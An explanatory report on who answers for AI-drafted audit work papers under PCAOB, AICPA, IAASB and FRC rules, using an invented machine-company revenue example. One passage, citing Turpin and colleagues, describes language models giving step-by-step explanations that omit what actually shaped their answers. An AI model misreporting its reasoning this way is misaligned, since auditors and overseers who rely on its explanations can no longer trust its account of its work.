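# Who Is Accountable for AI-Assisted Audits When Reviewers Cannot Check Every Output

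## What is an audit chain, and where does AI enter it?

In a financial audit, accountants who do not work for a company examine its accounts. The auditor then signs a short report giving an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly. Investors and lenders rarely see the books themselves, so they rely on that opinion.

The audit chain is the sequence of people and bodies, from the company's accounts staff to the regulator, who each rely on and answer for work that someone did earlier. Most of the people who vouch for the audit opinion have seen little of the books themselves. A clerk records a sale, a junior auditor checks the record, a manager reads the junior's notes, and a partner signs the opinion, relying partly on the manager's review.

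A misstatement is a wrong or missing amount or disclosure in the accounts, whether caused by a mistake or by fraud. It is material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. For a company with £200 million of revenue, a £500 error is not material, but a £12 million error almost certainly is. An audit offers reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

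Audit evidence is information that supports the auditor's conclusions after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. An invoice, for example, can serve as evidence once the auditor has compared it with the contract and the ledger. The auditor records that comparison in a work paper, a document in the audit file that covers what the auditor tested, what evidence they saw and what they concluded.

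### One revenue figure, from contract to regulator

An imaginary company sells machines and services them. It has 10,000 customer contracts and reports revenue of £200 million. Under one contract, the customer pays £30,000 up front, of which £21,000 is for a machine and £9,000 is for three years of servicing. The company delivers the machine on the first day of its financial year. It can count the £21,000 as revenue straight away but has to spread the £9,000 over three years, so the right revenue figure for this contract this year is £24,000.

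An accounts clerk reads the contract and makes the entry. If the clerk books the full £30,000, revenue is £6,000 too high, which is trivial on its own. If the clerk or a billing system makes the same mistake on 2,000 contracts, revenue is £12 million too high. The company's finance director then approves accounts that add up all these entries, relying on the clerks and systems to have got them right.

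The staff auditor is usually the first outsider to look at the contract, and often the only one. They compare it with the invoice, the delivery note and the bank receipt, work out the £24,000 themselves, and write the work paper. They rely on the company to hand over genuine documents and a complete list of contracts, though they also run some checks on both.

The audit manager reads the work paper but usually not the contract. From experience, the manager may notice that a delivery date falls after the year end, or that the junior accepted an explanation from the sales team without asking for proof. But the manager relies on the junior to have opened the documents and described them accurately.

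The manager reports to the engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit and its report. The partner concentrates on the riskiest areas (nearly always including revenue), reviews the errors the team found, decides whether the evidence is enough, and signs the report. An engagement quality reviewer, a second senior auditor from outside the team, reviews the main judgements before the firm issues the report. Here, those might include the company's method for splitting a price between machine and servicing. The reviewer works from the file and from conversations with the partner, and so is even further removed from the £30,000 contract.

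The firm is also a link in the chain. It supplies the methods, training and software that every team uses. Its quality management system, which US rules call quality control, consists of policies, tests and monitoring meant to ensure that all its audits meet the standards.

Outside the firm, a group of the company's directors called the audit committee oversees the accounts and the auditor. It can press management on questions the auditor raises, but it learns about the testing mainly from the partner. The regulator comes last. In the United States this is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies (PCAOB, 2024). In Britain it is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Inspectors select some audits and read the files, generally after the firm has signed, so they rely mostly on the work papers.

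### Partial checking is normal

The staff auditor in this story tests only a sample of the 10,000 contracts. Auditors who test revenue often do this, and often choose the sample by risk, according to the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Thomas Mackenzie, who runs audit technology at KPMG in the US, compared sampling to "dropping a bucket in a river" in an interview with Zaki, a business journalist. Sampling is still a respectable method, and it fits the promise of reasonable rather than absolute assurance.

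Reviewers take a similar shortcut. A manager reads the team's conclusions, traces a few of them back to the source documents, and spends the most time on whatever looks risky or odd. Repeating all the work of a team of six would take one manager roughly as many hours as the six spent together.

This has been tolerable partly because managers had few documents to review. If the team samples 50 contracts, it produces 50 test sheets, and at ten minutes each a manager can read them all in a little over a working day. The manager also knows who wrote them. A junior who has been careless on three sheets has probably been careless on others, and the manager can ask them what they actually looked at.

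### What the firms use AI for

Generative AI produces text or other content in response to a prompt. For example, an auditor might paste in a contract and ask for a summary of its payment terms. Agentic AI has some freedom to choose the steps it takes toward a goal. The FRC distinguishes the two by whether a system can pursue a goal across multiple steps without a person instructing it at each one. An agentic system usually contains one or more large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. One of them may be the "orchestrator", which plans the work and combines the results.

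Firms commonly promise to keep a "human in the loop", which the FRC defines as a person who directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs while it runs. How much that person reviews can vary widely with the type of tool. A person using a non-agentic tool prompts each action and reviews it as appropriate, while a person using an agentic tool may set the goal and then check only at certain control points.

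For the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), the regulator's staff interviewed firms that together audit most of the US stock market by value. At the time, the firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research, such as writing first drafts of memos or searching accounting guidance. Some firms banned it from audit procedures because of concerns about privacy and reliability. Some also said that they had not changed their review policies, so whoever used the tool remained responsible for the work, and supervisors should review it as diligently as any other. Supervisors could easily follow this policy while the AI output they reviewed was mostly memos and research.

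By 2026, all of the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) were building agents into their audit platforms, the software in which teams plan the work and keep the file. KPMG (2025) announced agents to check expenses against supporting documents and to find liabilities missing from a company's books. Mackenzie told Zaki that the expense agent identifies the expenses that need testing, takes in the source documents, extracts the dates and amounts, generates the work paper and runs the test, and that a person then reviews the outcome. The agent has taken over nearly everything the staff auditor did in the revenue example.

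Deloitte has launched a network of AI agents for its nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff (Deloitte, 2026). CPA Practice Advisor's *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* lists tasks that include drafting documentation and developing preliminary conclusions for professionals to review. CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025) reports that PwC's auditors use a tool named Evidence Match for cash, fixed assets, receivables and payables. PwC's US web page *Experience beyond numbers* describes tools that carry forward last year's information and that review and document supporting schedules. PwC also says there that its people make every judgement and sign-off.

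The largest announcement came from EY (2026), which has put AI agents into the platform that 130,000 staff use on 160,000 audits and expects them to support all audit activities by 2028. At launch, the agents only assigned tasks, requested information, drafted review notes and summarised documents already in the file, according to Accounting Today's *EY assurance professionals get access to AI agents*. EY expected them to help draft standard work papers later in the year.

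These are mostly the firms' own accounts, written to impress clients, and the number of staff with access to a tool is a poor guide to how many work papers it drafts. In March 2026, eight days before EY's announcement, the FRC's director of regulatory standards, Mark Babington, was more cautious. He wrote in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that AI adoption was accelerating and that agentic AI "is expected to follow". Still, some firms have clearly deployed AI to draft work papers, which they had previously mentioned to regulators only as an idea.

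AI is also used higher up the chain, in review. Deloitte offers a generative AI tool that does initial reviews of audit documentation and suggests how to make it clearer and more consistent. With this tool and EY's drafted review notes, one program can write a work paper and another can make the first comments on it before a manager opens the file.

KPMG's British firm has conducted the most extensive publicly known trial of AI in auditing. In the 2026 trial, Project Exponential, it ran AI agents through an entire audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized London-listed companies, alongside the normal human audit. According to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which drew on a Financial Times report, a team that included two partners spent four months building more than 100 agents, which gathered and analysed data in every phase and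 drafted preliminary conclusions. KPMG did not use the results to sign off the accounts.

Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, reported that Cath Burnet, the firm's head of audit, said the AI-based audit matched the normal one "in most cases". This is KPMG's assessment of its own system, based on one company. Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, reported that staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off the results. Burnet told the Financial Times that people also had to step in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's records. A trial with that much supervision is weak evidence of how the agents would perform with less. KPMG plans to extend it to as many as 20 larger audits, though Burnet cautioned that few companies have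 clean enough data to use AI on a large scale.

### Ten thousand test sheets

The firms' main argument for using AI is that it lets them test more of the data. Burnet told Ingham that auditors used to take "quite a sampled approach" but can now test the complete set of data with AI. Horlin (2025), in *AI-native audit*, makes the same case for PwC Australia. A speaker at the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) said that audit firms were already using AI tools to assess complete sets of journal entries, the individual lines in a company's ledger.

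Contracts are harder, because someone has to read them. In one of the FRC's worked examples, a language model reads every contract and extracts terms that may signal risk, such as a refund clause. The tool uses these terms to score each contract, and human auditors test those that score above a threshold. The firm asks auditors to judge whether the overall result fits what they know of the company, but not to check the scoring contract by contract.

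KPMG's expense agent drafts the work paper as well. Suppose a firm builds a similar tool for contracts and uses it to audit the machine company. The tool reads all 10,000 contracts and drafts a test sheet for each. Each sheet lists the price, the delivery date, the split between machine and servicing, the revenue the company should have recorded and the revenue it did record, then concludes whether the two revenue figures agree. The example is invented, but each step resembles something a firm or regulator has described.

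A person needs about ten minutes to check a sheet against its contract. Checking 10,000 sheets would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year for one auditor. The team has 60 hours, which is enough for 360 sheets.

In the old audit, the team tested 50 contracts and a manager read all 50 sheets. Now every contract has a sheet, but people read fewer than 4% of them. The team tests more of the company's revenue and reads more sheets than it used to, yet its conclusion on revenue now rests on 9,640 documents that nobody has opened. KPMG advertises agents that document their reasoning at every step. This better audit trail helps an auditor trace a single sheet, but it gives an auditor with 10,000 sheets even more to read.

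## Who answers for a work paper that an AI produced?

The 9,640 test sheets that nobody opened are still part of the machine company's audit file. Under current rules, people must answer for them, and each person in the audit chain answers for something slightly different.

The rules depend on the company being audited. The PCAOB writes the standards for audits of US public companies, and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, writes them for most other US audits. Many other countries use or adapt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In PCAOB standards, "must" marks an unconditional requirement. An auditor can depart from a "should" only by showing that another action met the same objective.

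### The company and the person who ran the tool

Suppose the machine company made the £12 million revenue error, and the audit tool passed all 2,000 affected contracts as correct. The company's managers answer for the wrong figure. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, which sets out an auditor's general duties, makes the accounts and their preparation "management's responsibility" and the auditor responsible for expressing an opinion on them. Managers remain responsible for the accounts even if the company used AI to make the entries or the auditor gave a clean opinion.

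Many companies are still learning to control AI systems. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US public company auditors, surveyed audit partners in spring 2026. The CAQ's *Audit Insider* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of them described AI governance at their largest client as developing or early stage, and only 6% called it advanced. These are impressions, but the partners have to decide how far to trust their clients' systems.

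Auditors answer for missing an error in an AI-produced work paper if they should have caught it. AS 1000 requires an auditor to exercise "due professional care in all matters related to the audit", with no exemption for work done by software. Due care includes reasonable diligence and professional scepticism, and a sceptical auditor isn't satisfied with "evidence that is less than persuasive". The international ethics code for accountants is more specific and requires an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose.

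For the staff auditor who runs the contract tool, due care probably means checking that all 10,000 contracts went in, following up the ones the tool flagged, and reading enough sheets to see whether the tool works on this company's contracts. Due care is a standard of conduct, so a careful auditor can miss an error without breaching it. An auditor who read no sheets would find the work much harder to defend.

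It isn't always clear who ran the tool. In an agentic platform, a central team at the firm might configure the contract test, and the software might start it as soon as the client uploads its ledger. The staff auditor would then find 10,000 finished sheets. Whoever accepts the sheets into the file would most likely answer for them, but neither AS 1000 nor the PCAOB's supervision standard addresses this situation.

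### The manager and the engagement partner

That supervision standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, lets the engagement partner share supervision with other team members, who then take on the duties that go with it. For the revenue test, the audit manager should first tell the staff what the test is for and how much of it to do, and direct them to raise significant problems as they come up. Before the firm releases its report, the manager should review whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the work met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions.

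With 10,000 sheets, the manager has to make that evaluation from a small fraction of the work. It is also harder to tell whether anyone did the work at all. If a junior writes that they compared a contract with the bank receipt, the manager can ask them about it, but an AI-drafted sheet may contain the same sentence whether or not the tool made the comparison.

Under AS 1201, the amount of supervision depends on the company, the procedures, the risk of material misstatement and the "knowledge, skill, and ability" of each team member. Revenue is usually a high-risk area, so it needs closer supervision than an area such as office rent.

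The manager also needs enough hours. Under the PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control*, a firm should aim to staff audits with people who have the "competence, objectivity, and time" they need. A manager who gets 60 hours to review 10,000 sheets can therefore fairly complain about the firm, but probably can't use the lack of time to excuse a poor review.

The partner is "responsible for the engagement and its performance", and help from a manager "does not replace or reduce" that responsibility. The partner must personally review enough documentation to determine that the audit went as planned, that the team handled significant judgements and issues properly, that sufficient evidence supports the opinion, and that the team identified and made the required communications. The review must include documents on significant findings and those that the engagement quality reviewer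 has to see.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that AS 1000 combined four older standards and that related amendments clarified the partner's duty of care in supervision and review. The notice gives the growing use of audit software as one reason for the update, but AS 1000 contains no separate rule for software.

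International rules also put the partner in charge of quality. According to the IAASB's *Introduction to ISA 220 (Revised)*, a fact sheet on the board's standard for managing audit quality, partners have to be satisfied that their involvement was "sufficient and appropriate" for them to take overall responsibility. A partner who first hears of the contract tool from a summary memo on the day of signing would struggle to meet that test. The IAASB's *ISA 220 (Revised)* also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

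### The second reviewer and the firm

The engagement quality reviewer has a narrower job. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1220*, the reviewer evaluates the team's "significant judgments", including its response to significant risks, by talking to the team and reading documents "to the extent necessary". A single test sheet would rarely count as a significant judgment, but the decision to base the revenue conclusion on 10,000 AI-drafted sheets, of which people read 360, almost certainly would.

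The firm cannot let the company use the audit report until the reviewer approves. The reviewer may approve only if they are "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency", such as a failure to obtain enough evidence. This gives the reviewer a veto, but its use depends on what the reviewer learns. The AICPA's *SQMS 2*, which covers these reviews under the institute's own standards, states that the review does not evaluate whether the entire audit complied with the rules. The review also does not reduce the partner's responsibility. A reviewer who thinks 360 sheets are too few can refuse approval, but must leave the decision about further testing to the partner and the team.

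The firm answers for the tool itself. QC 1000 makes the firm's highest-ranking executive "ultimately responsible and accountable" for the quality control system, which covers "technological resources". These are generally computer applications, infrastructure and processes, and the firm should have policies to ensure they have the necessary "capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability, and security".

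In *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026), PCAOB staff confirmed that AI tools belong in this category. They wrote that integrity and reliability may matter more than the other characteristics for AI used on audits, because auditors will base decisions on the outputs. Their answers, which are not binding rules, also allow a firm to write one set of policies for a whole group of tools, such as everything that uses AI. This is sensible for passwords and data storage, but a policy that covers both an expense checker and a contract reader can't establish much about how well the contract reader interprets refund clauses.

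If a firm obtains its tools from a third-party provider, it should understand how the provider develops and maintains them, and adapt them where necessary. QC 1000 defines such providers as suppliers of resources "designed specifically" for audits or quality control. Read literally, this definition may exclude the developer of a general-purpose language model that a firm uses to build its own contract-reading tool. The firm would still answer for that tool, because it would be a technological resource.

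The international equivalent, ISQM 1, also requires firms to have appropriate technological resources. The IAASB released it with ISA 220 (Revised) in December 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

A firm also has to monitor its audits, which includes inspecting at least one completed audit by each partner on a regular cycle. Its response to a problem matters a great deal when thousands of teams share one tool. The original QC 1000 required firms that found a deficiency in one audit to check for similar ones in others. According to the PCAOB (2026), amendments adopted in September limit this duty to deficiencies that led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. The firm clearly has to look at its other audits if the contract reader passes £12 million of false revenue, but it may not have to if the reader just puts the wrong date on some sheets. That same dating fault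 could do more damage at a company where the date decides which year a sale belongs to.

The table applies these duties to the machine company. The last column estimates how much each role could manage in the example, because the standards set no such amounts.

| Role | Answers for | Can the role delegate it? | What the role can check in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company management | The accounts, including their preparation | The work, but not the responsibility | The company's own contracts, systems and entries |
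| Staff auditor | Due care in running the tool and using its results | No | Whether all contracts went in, the flagged contracts and most of the 360 sheets |
| Audit manager | The supervision and review the partner assigned | Some of the review, if the partner agrees | Some of the 360 sheets, and odd patterns in the full results |
| Engagement partner | The whole audit and its report | Tasks, but not primary responsibility | The significant issues, the case for using the tool and a few sheets |
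| Engagement quality reviewer | The evaluation of significant judgements, and approval of the report | Assistants can help, but the approval is the reviewer's own | The team's reasons for relying on the tool, and perhaps a few sheets |
| The firm | The quality control system, including its tools | It can buy tools and assign roles, but its top executive remains accountable | Tests of the tool before release, and problems across many audits |

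### Do the rules treat AI as a tool?

By defining who takes part in an audit, these PCAOB standards imply that AI is a tool and not a member of the audit team, though none states this explicitly. In QC 1000, "firm personnel" are partners, accountants and other professional staff, and "other participants" are outside firms, accountants, professionals or organisations. Under AS 1000, auditors are expected to become competent through education, supervised experience and training. ISA 220 (Revised) likewise defines the engagement team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures.

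The rule for contractors comes closest to covering an AI agent. A contractor counts as firm personnel if they work under the firm's direction and function as its employee. The PCAOB's staff suggest asking whether the firm controls what the contractor works on and how they do it, how long the arrangement lasts, and whether the contractor works mostly for the firm. An AI agent that drafts test sheets all year would meet some of these criteria more clearly than many human contractors. It doesn't count as firm personnel only because the rule applies to an "individual".

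The profession also holds auditors responsible for work that an AI produced. In October 2026 the AICPA issued a practice aid on AI for auditors. According to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), the aid leaves auditors responsible for supervision, review and conclusions. Engagement partners should understand the AI tools in use, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them correctly. Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor, said that "the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion".

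This approach makes sense because nobody can question an AI contract reader under oath or take away its licence. If the tool counted as a team member, the partner would still answer for the whole audit, but the staff auditor could say that the sheets were a colleague's work.

But "tool" is a broad category. A spreadsheet adds up a column the same way every time, and its user knows what the total should mean. The contract reader interprets documents and writes conclusions, which used to be the junior's job. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026), a list of problems people have raised with the international standards, notes that it is unclear what "automated tools and techniques" covers. Some people had asked whether the term includes the platform that holds the audit file, or Microsoft Excel when an auditor uses it for routine calculations. A manager can learn little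 about how closely to supervise an AI agent from a label that might also cover Excel.

### Assistants, specialists and other auditors

Long before AI, auditors relied on work they hadn't done themselves, and the standards have detailed rules for it. Each set of rules partly fits the contract reader.

The rules for assistants are written on the assumption that the person doing the work may notice problems. Under AS 1201, every team member is responsible for bringing significant accounting and auditing concerns to the right people. A junior who reads a contract and gets an evasive answer from the sales director should tell the manager. The AI contract reader can flag what its designers set it to flag, but it has no duty to raise concerns, and the staff auditor who does have that duty hasn't read most of the contracts.

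The guidance on how closely to supervise an assistant also fits the reader badly. Since the reader isn't a team member, its sheets are formally the work of the staff auditor who ran it, and the manager should take that auditor's skill into account. A very capable auditor running a weak tool would therefore seem to need little supervision. The manager should also consider the risk and the type of procedure, which would favor closer supervision, but the guidance doesn't list the tool's reliability as a separate factor.

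Specialists, such as an actuary who helps audit a pension liability, look like a better match for AI tools, because auditors often can't redo a specialist's work. The partner or manager and the specialist agree on who will test the data and assess the assumptions. The partner or manager then obtains the specialist's report and compares it with the other evidence. If the specialist lacks a reasonable basis for an important assumption, or the report contains disclaimers that affect its use, the team ordinarily has to do more work. Most of this would be good practice with an AI tool too.

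However, AS 1201 defines a specialist as "a person" with expertise in a field "other than accounting or auditing", and reading sales contracts to test revenue is ordinary audit work. The actuary also writes only one report, which the partner can read in full, while the AI produces more than reviewers can check.

The closest comparison in scale is with another audit firm. When a US firm audits a company with a large French subsidiary, a French firm may do the work there, and the US team may see only part of the file. As lead auditor, the US firm should tell the French firm in writing what to test, which risks it has identified and how large an error it can tolerate. It should obtain a written description of the planned procedures and, afterwards, a written affirmation that the French firm followed its instructions. It also chooses which documents to review, based on how much supervision the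 work needs.

If the French firm brings in a third firm, the lead auditor should evaluate how well the French firm supervised it. The structure is similar when an orchestrator hands tasks to other agents, but this rule covers only audit firms, and AS 1201 has no rule on how a partner should evaluate one program's supervision of another.

In *Responsibilities of Lead Auditors to Conduct High-Quality Audits When Involving Other Auditors*, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warn lead auditors not to be complacent about other firms in their own network. They describe it as a common mistake to assume that quality is consistent across a network. Audit teams could easily make the same mistake about an AI tool because it carries their firm's name and the firm approved it.

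The rules for using other audit firms differ from those for using AI in two ways. The French firm owes due professional care for its own work, while the developer of a language model has no such duty under the PCAOB's standards. A lead auditor also has to do enough of the audit itself. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, the partner judges this by weighing the importance and risk of the parts the lead firm audits, and how far the firm supervises the rest. AS 1000, AS 1201 and QC 1000 contain no similar test of how much of an audit people have to do themselves. The AS 2101 test is probably the most useful rule to borrow, because without it a team could let agents do nearly all the testing and still formally have a partner, a manager and a reviewer in the required roles.

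### Does someone have to read every output?

None of the standards described here requires a person to read every AI output. The partner must review "documentation sufficient" to reach certain conclusions, and the engagement quality reviewer reads only as much as necessary.

The manager's duty is more open to interpretation. AS 1201 directs supervisors to review the work of team members, without exempting any of it, which could be read to mean that someone other than the preparer has to look at every sheet. But the review is meant to evaluate whether the work supports the conclusions, and the standard lets the extent of supervision vary with risk, so it could also be read to allow some sheets to go unread. Both readings led to the same result when the manager had 50 sheets and read them all.

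The looser reading is more convincing, because it is hard to see why the standard would list factors for deciding the extent of supervision if the manager always had to review everything. The manager still has to conclude that the work behind the other 9,640 sheets was done and supports the revenue figure, and needs some reason to believe this. That reason might come from a sample of sheets, an independent estimate of total revenue, or good tests of the tool. The standards don't specify how strong it has to be when people have read less than 4% of the work.

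A firm could also change how the work looks by saving the results in a different format. If the tool saves 10,000 separate documents, a regulator's inspector will see 9,640 work papers that nobody reviewed. If it saves the same results as one spreadsheet with 10,000 rows, the inspector will see one work paper that a manager reviewed by reading the conclusion and testing 360 rows. In both cases, a person has checked 360 contracts. The documentation rules don't resolve this. The IAASB's *Audit Documentation When Using Automated Tools and Techniques*, which is non-binding support material, notes that the board's documentation standard treats automated and manual tools alike.

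### The rules as of December 2026

According to *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, an article from the California accountants' society CalCPA, "legacy standards" still largely govern AI tools in US audits. The biggest near-term change is QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB postponed it by a year, along with a new ethics standard on integrity and objectivity and changes to AS 1220. The SEC approved the latest amendments to QC 1000 on 2 November.

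Most of those amendments reduce the burden on firms. They cut the time a firm must keep records of its quality control system from seven years to five, and let it choose the date of its annual evaluation. They also remove a requirement that firms auditing more than 100 public companies have someone independent of the firm assess the main judgements in that evaluation. That person could have questioned a firm's confidence in its own AI tools. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism* quotes one official who did not think the release made "an obvious case for rescission". The PCAOB's summary of the amendments lists no change to the requirements for technological resources.

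Inspectors may soon look more closely at those requirements. In July 2026 the PCAOB appointed a council to advise it on modernising inspections, and the CAQ reports that one of the council's three focus areas is centring inspections on firms' quality control systems. An inspector who starts with the system could ask how the firm approved its contract reader, instead of first learning about the tool from one company's audit file.

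The PCAOB isn't writing a standard on AI. Its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists data and technology as a research project, which could lead to new standards, staff guidance or just more research. The staff also plan guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by auditors and in companies' financial reporting, but the agenda gives no date for it. AI researchers normally reserve that term for systems far more capable than any human. The PCAOB seems to mean AI in general, since it lists the term alongside data analytics and automation as something that auditors and companies increasingly use.

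The AICPA has moved faster, though it has issued advice rather than new requirements. It published questions and answers on the use of technology in audits in October 2025 (Ho, *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits*) and followed them with the practice aid a year later. It plans to add more questions and answers on auditors' own use of AI. The IAASB is still working through its catalogue of technology problems, and one proposed action is to find a replacement for the word "automated".

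## When does an AI output count as evidence, and what must the file show?

The audit manager needs a reason to believe the 9,640 test sheets that nobody opened. Auditing standards require the sheets, if used as evidence, to be relevant and reliable enough to support a conclusion. The standards also require the file to let an experienced auditor from outside the audit understand what the team did and concluded.

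A sheet can pass either test and fail the other. It may give the right revenue figure without identifying the documents behind it, which makes it a poor record, or it may have perfect references but contain the wrong delivery date.

### When information becomes evidence

In audits of US public companies, evidence is relevant under the PCAOB's *AS 1105* if it bears on what the auditor is trying to find out. The machine company's contract shows the price but not that the machine arrived, so the auditor also needs the delivery note.

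Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. A confirmation that a bank sends straight to the auditor is generally more reliable than a bank statement that the finance director forwards. If the company supplies a list of its contracts, the auditor should test whether the list is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over it. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors also have to consider whether the company could have altered electronic documents it received from others, such as PDFs it uploads in bulk for the audit.

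An AI-drafted test sheet is hard to place in this ranking because it isn't a new source. Its price and delivery date come from the company's documents, so the sheet can't be more reliable than they are, and it will be less reliable if the tool misreads them. If a salesperson signed a side letter letting the customer return the machine, and nobody uploaded it, the sheet will be wrong even if the tool read every uploaded page correctly.

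The company may also have used AI to prepare the information. As Bacudo reports, the AICPA's practice aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other parts of the business. If the machine company's own AI system extracted the service periods from its contracts, the auditor needs the contracts themselves, because feeding the extracts into another AI tool would only use one AI system to check another.

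How reliable an output must be depends on how the auditor uses it. In the FRC's contract example, auditors use the AI's scores only to choose which contracts to test. A bad score may lead them to test the wrong contract, but the evidence about revenue still comes from their own testing. The machine company's tool also does the testing, so an error on a sheet goes directly into the evidence.

The FRC also warns that an AI procedure covering every item may be less conclusive about each item than traditional testing, and that comparing the two numerically may be impossible. Ten thousand sheets may still be better evidence than 50 contracts that a person tested carefully, but the firm has to show why.

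### What the file has to show

*ISA 230*, the international standard on documentation, and the PCAOB's *AS 1215* both require the file to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand which procedures the team carried out, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file also has to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when.

Under ISA 230, auditors can explain the file orally, but an oral explanation isn't adequate support on its own. If nobody wrote down why the team trusted the contract reader, a partner's memory of the reasons won't be enough for an inspector two years later.

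AS 1215 also requires copies or abstracts of significant contracts the auditor inspected. AI tools can produce abstracts with little effort, but an inspector who reads only a faulty abstract will repeat its mistake. Saving a copy of the contract and linking each extracted figure to the clause it came from is much more useful than an abstract alone.

In the US, AS 1215 gives the team 14 days after the firm releases its report to complete the file, down from 45. For smaller firms, the shorter limit applies only to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. After that deadline, the team can't remove anything from the file, and if it adds a document, it has to record who added it, when and why. ISA 230 suggests a limit of 60 days from the date of the report.

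Saving prompts and outputs during the audit is therefore safest. A team that looks for them three weeks after the report may find that the vendor has deleted them. It could run the tool again, but the new output would show only what the tool does now.

### If the tool gives two answers

Suppose the machine company's £30,000 contract contains a two-year warranty and the three-year service agreement. On Monday, the contract reader applies the warranty's two-year term to the £9,000 service fee and reports that the company should have recorded £25,500 this year. On Wednesday, the same tool correctly spreads the fee over three years and reports £24,000.

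The FRC lists unjustified inconsistency with earlier outputs as one way a language model can fail. This inconsistency arises partly from deliberate randomness. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's output more repeatable, but doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups, and the size of a group affected the order in which the server added numbers. This produced tiny rounding differences that occasionally changed a word, after which the rest of the answer could change too. When the researchers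 modified the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers matched. An audit firm that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model usually depends on the vendor to do it.

Updates can cause larger changes. A vendor may replace a model between the team's interim work in October and its final work in January, so the two halves of one revenue test come from different models. Firms can reduce this risk by fixing the version they use. In one example from the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a firm freezes its model before audit teams use it and lets them open only the latest approved version of the tool. For a third-party tool that changes continuously and has no version numbers, the FRC expects the firm to document how it ensures the tool remains suitable.

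Even a firm that specifies a fixed model version may not be able to repeat the test years later. US firms must keep audit files for seven years, but few AI vendors keep a model available that long.

Neither documentation standard requires an inspector to be able to reproduce an output. Two junior auditors wouldn't describe a contract in the same words either. The inspector has to understand the work, which is possible if the file contains the documents, the prompt, the original output and the checks. Repeatability matters more for judging whether an output is reliable. The manager can ignore a second run that changes only a few adjectives, but if a figure changes from £25,500 to £24,000, at least one of the answers is wrong.

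It is less clear whether the team has to keep Monday's answer. ISA 230 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts, but both standards require them to document information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. The FRC lets auditors judge whether to record every run or only the last. For one £1,500 difference, the last run is probably enough. If the tool changed its answer on 300 of the 10,000 contracts, leaving out the earlier runs would hide important evidence about the tool.

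### If the explanation isn't the reason

A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not the stated reason determined its answer. If the sheet gives the revenue as £24,000 "because clause 7 provides three years of servicing", that explanation may or may not be a record of how the tool reached the figure.

Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models were much weaker than today's, but an auditor still can't establish why a tool reached an answer just by reading its explanation.

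The FRC's documentation guidance defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions. It accepts approximate, after-the-fact explanations of how the inputs influenced the output, and doesn't require an account of the model's true inner workings. This is realistic, because nobody can fully explain a large neural network in terms an audit partner could use.

Approximate explanations can also be useful. In the FRC's example, a tool looks for unusual journal entries and shows which features made each one stand out. It flags some entries because their values are uncommon for their descriptions. The auditors find that these values are correct, which makes them suspicious of other entries with the same description that the tool hadn't flagged. They investigate those and find that someone recorded the wrong description, although the transactions are genuine. They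 couldn't have done this with a risk score alone.

The FRC's later guidance on generative AI suggests including the tool's chain of thought (its written reasoning steps) so that auditors don't misinterpret the output. These steps may help auditors find a mistake, but they are weak evidence that the answer is right. For the machine company, the useful part of the explanation is the reference to clause 7, because an auditor can open the clause and check whether it provides three years of servicing, regardless of why the tool cited it.

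### What the August 2026 drafts would change

The IAASB is rewriting three of its central standards: ISA 330 on responding to risks, ISA 500 on evidence, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare figures with what they expect. It published the drafts on 5 August 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 December, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*.

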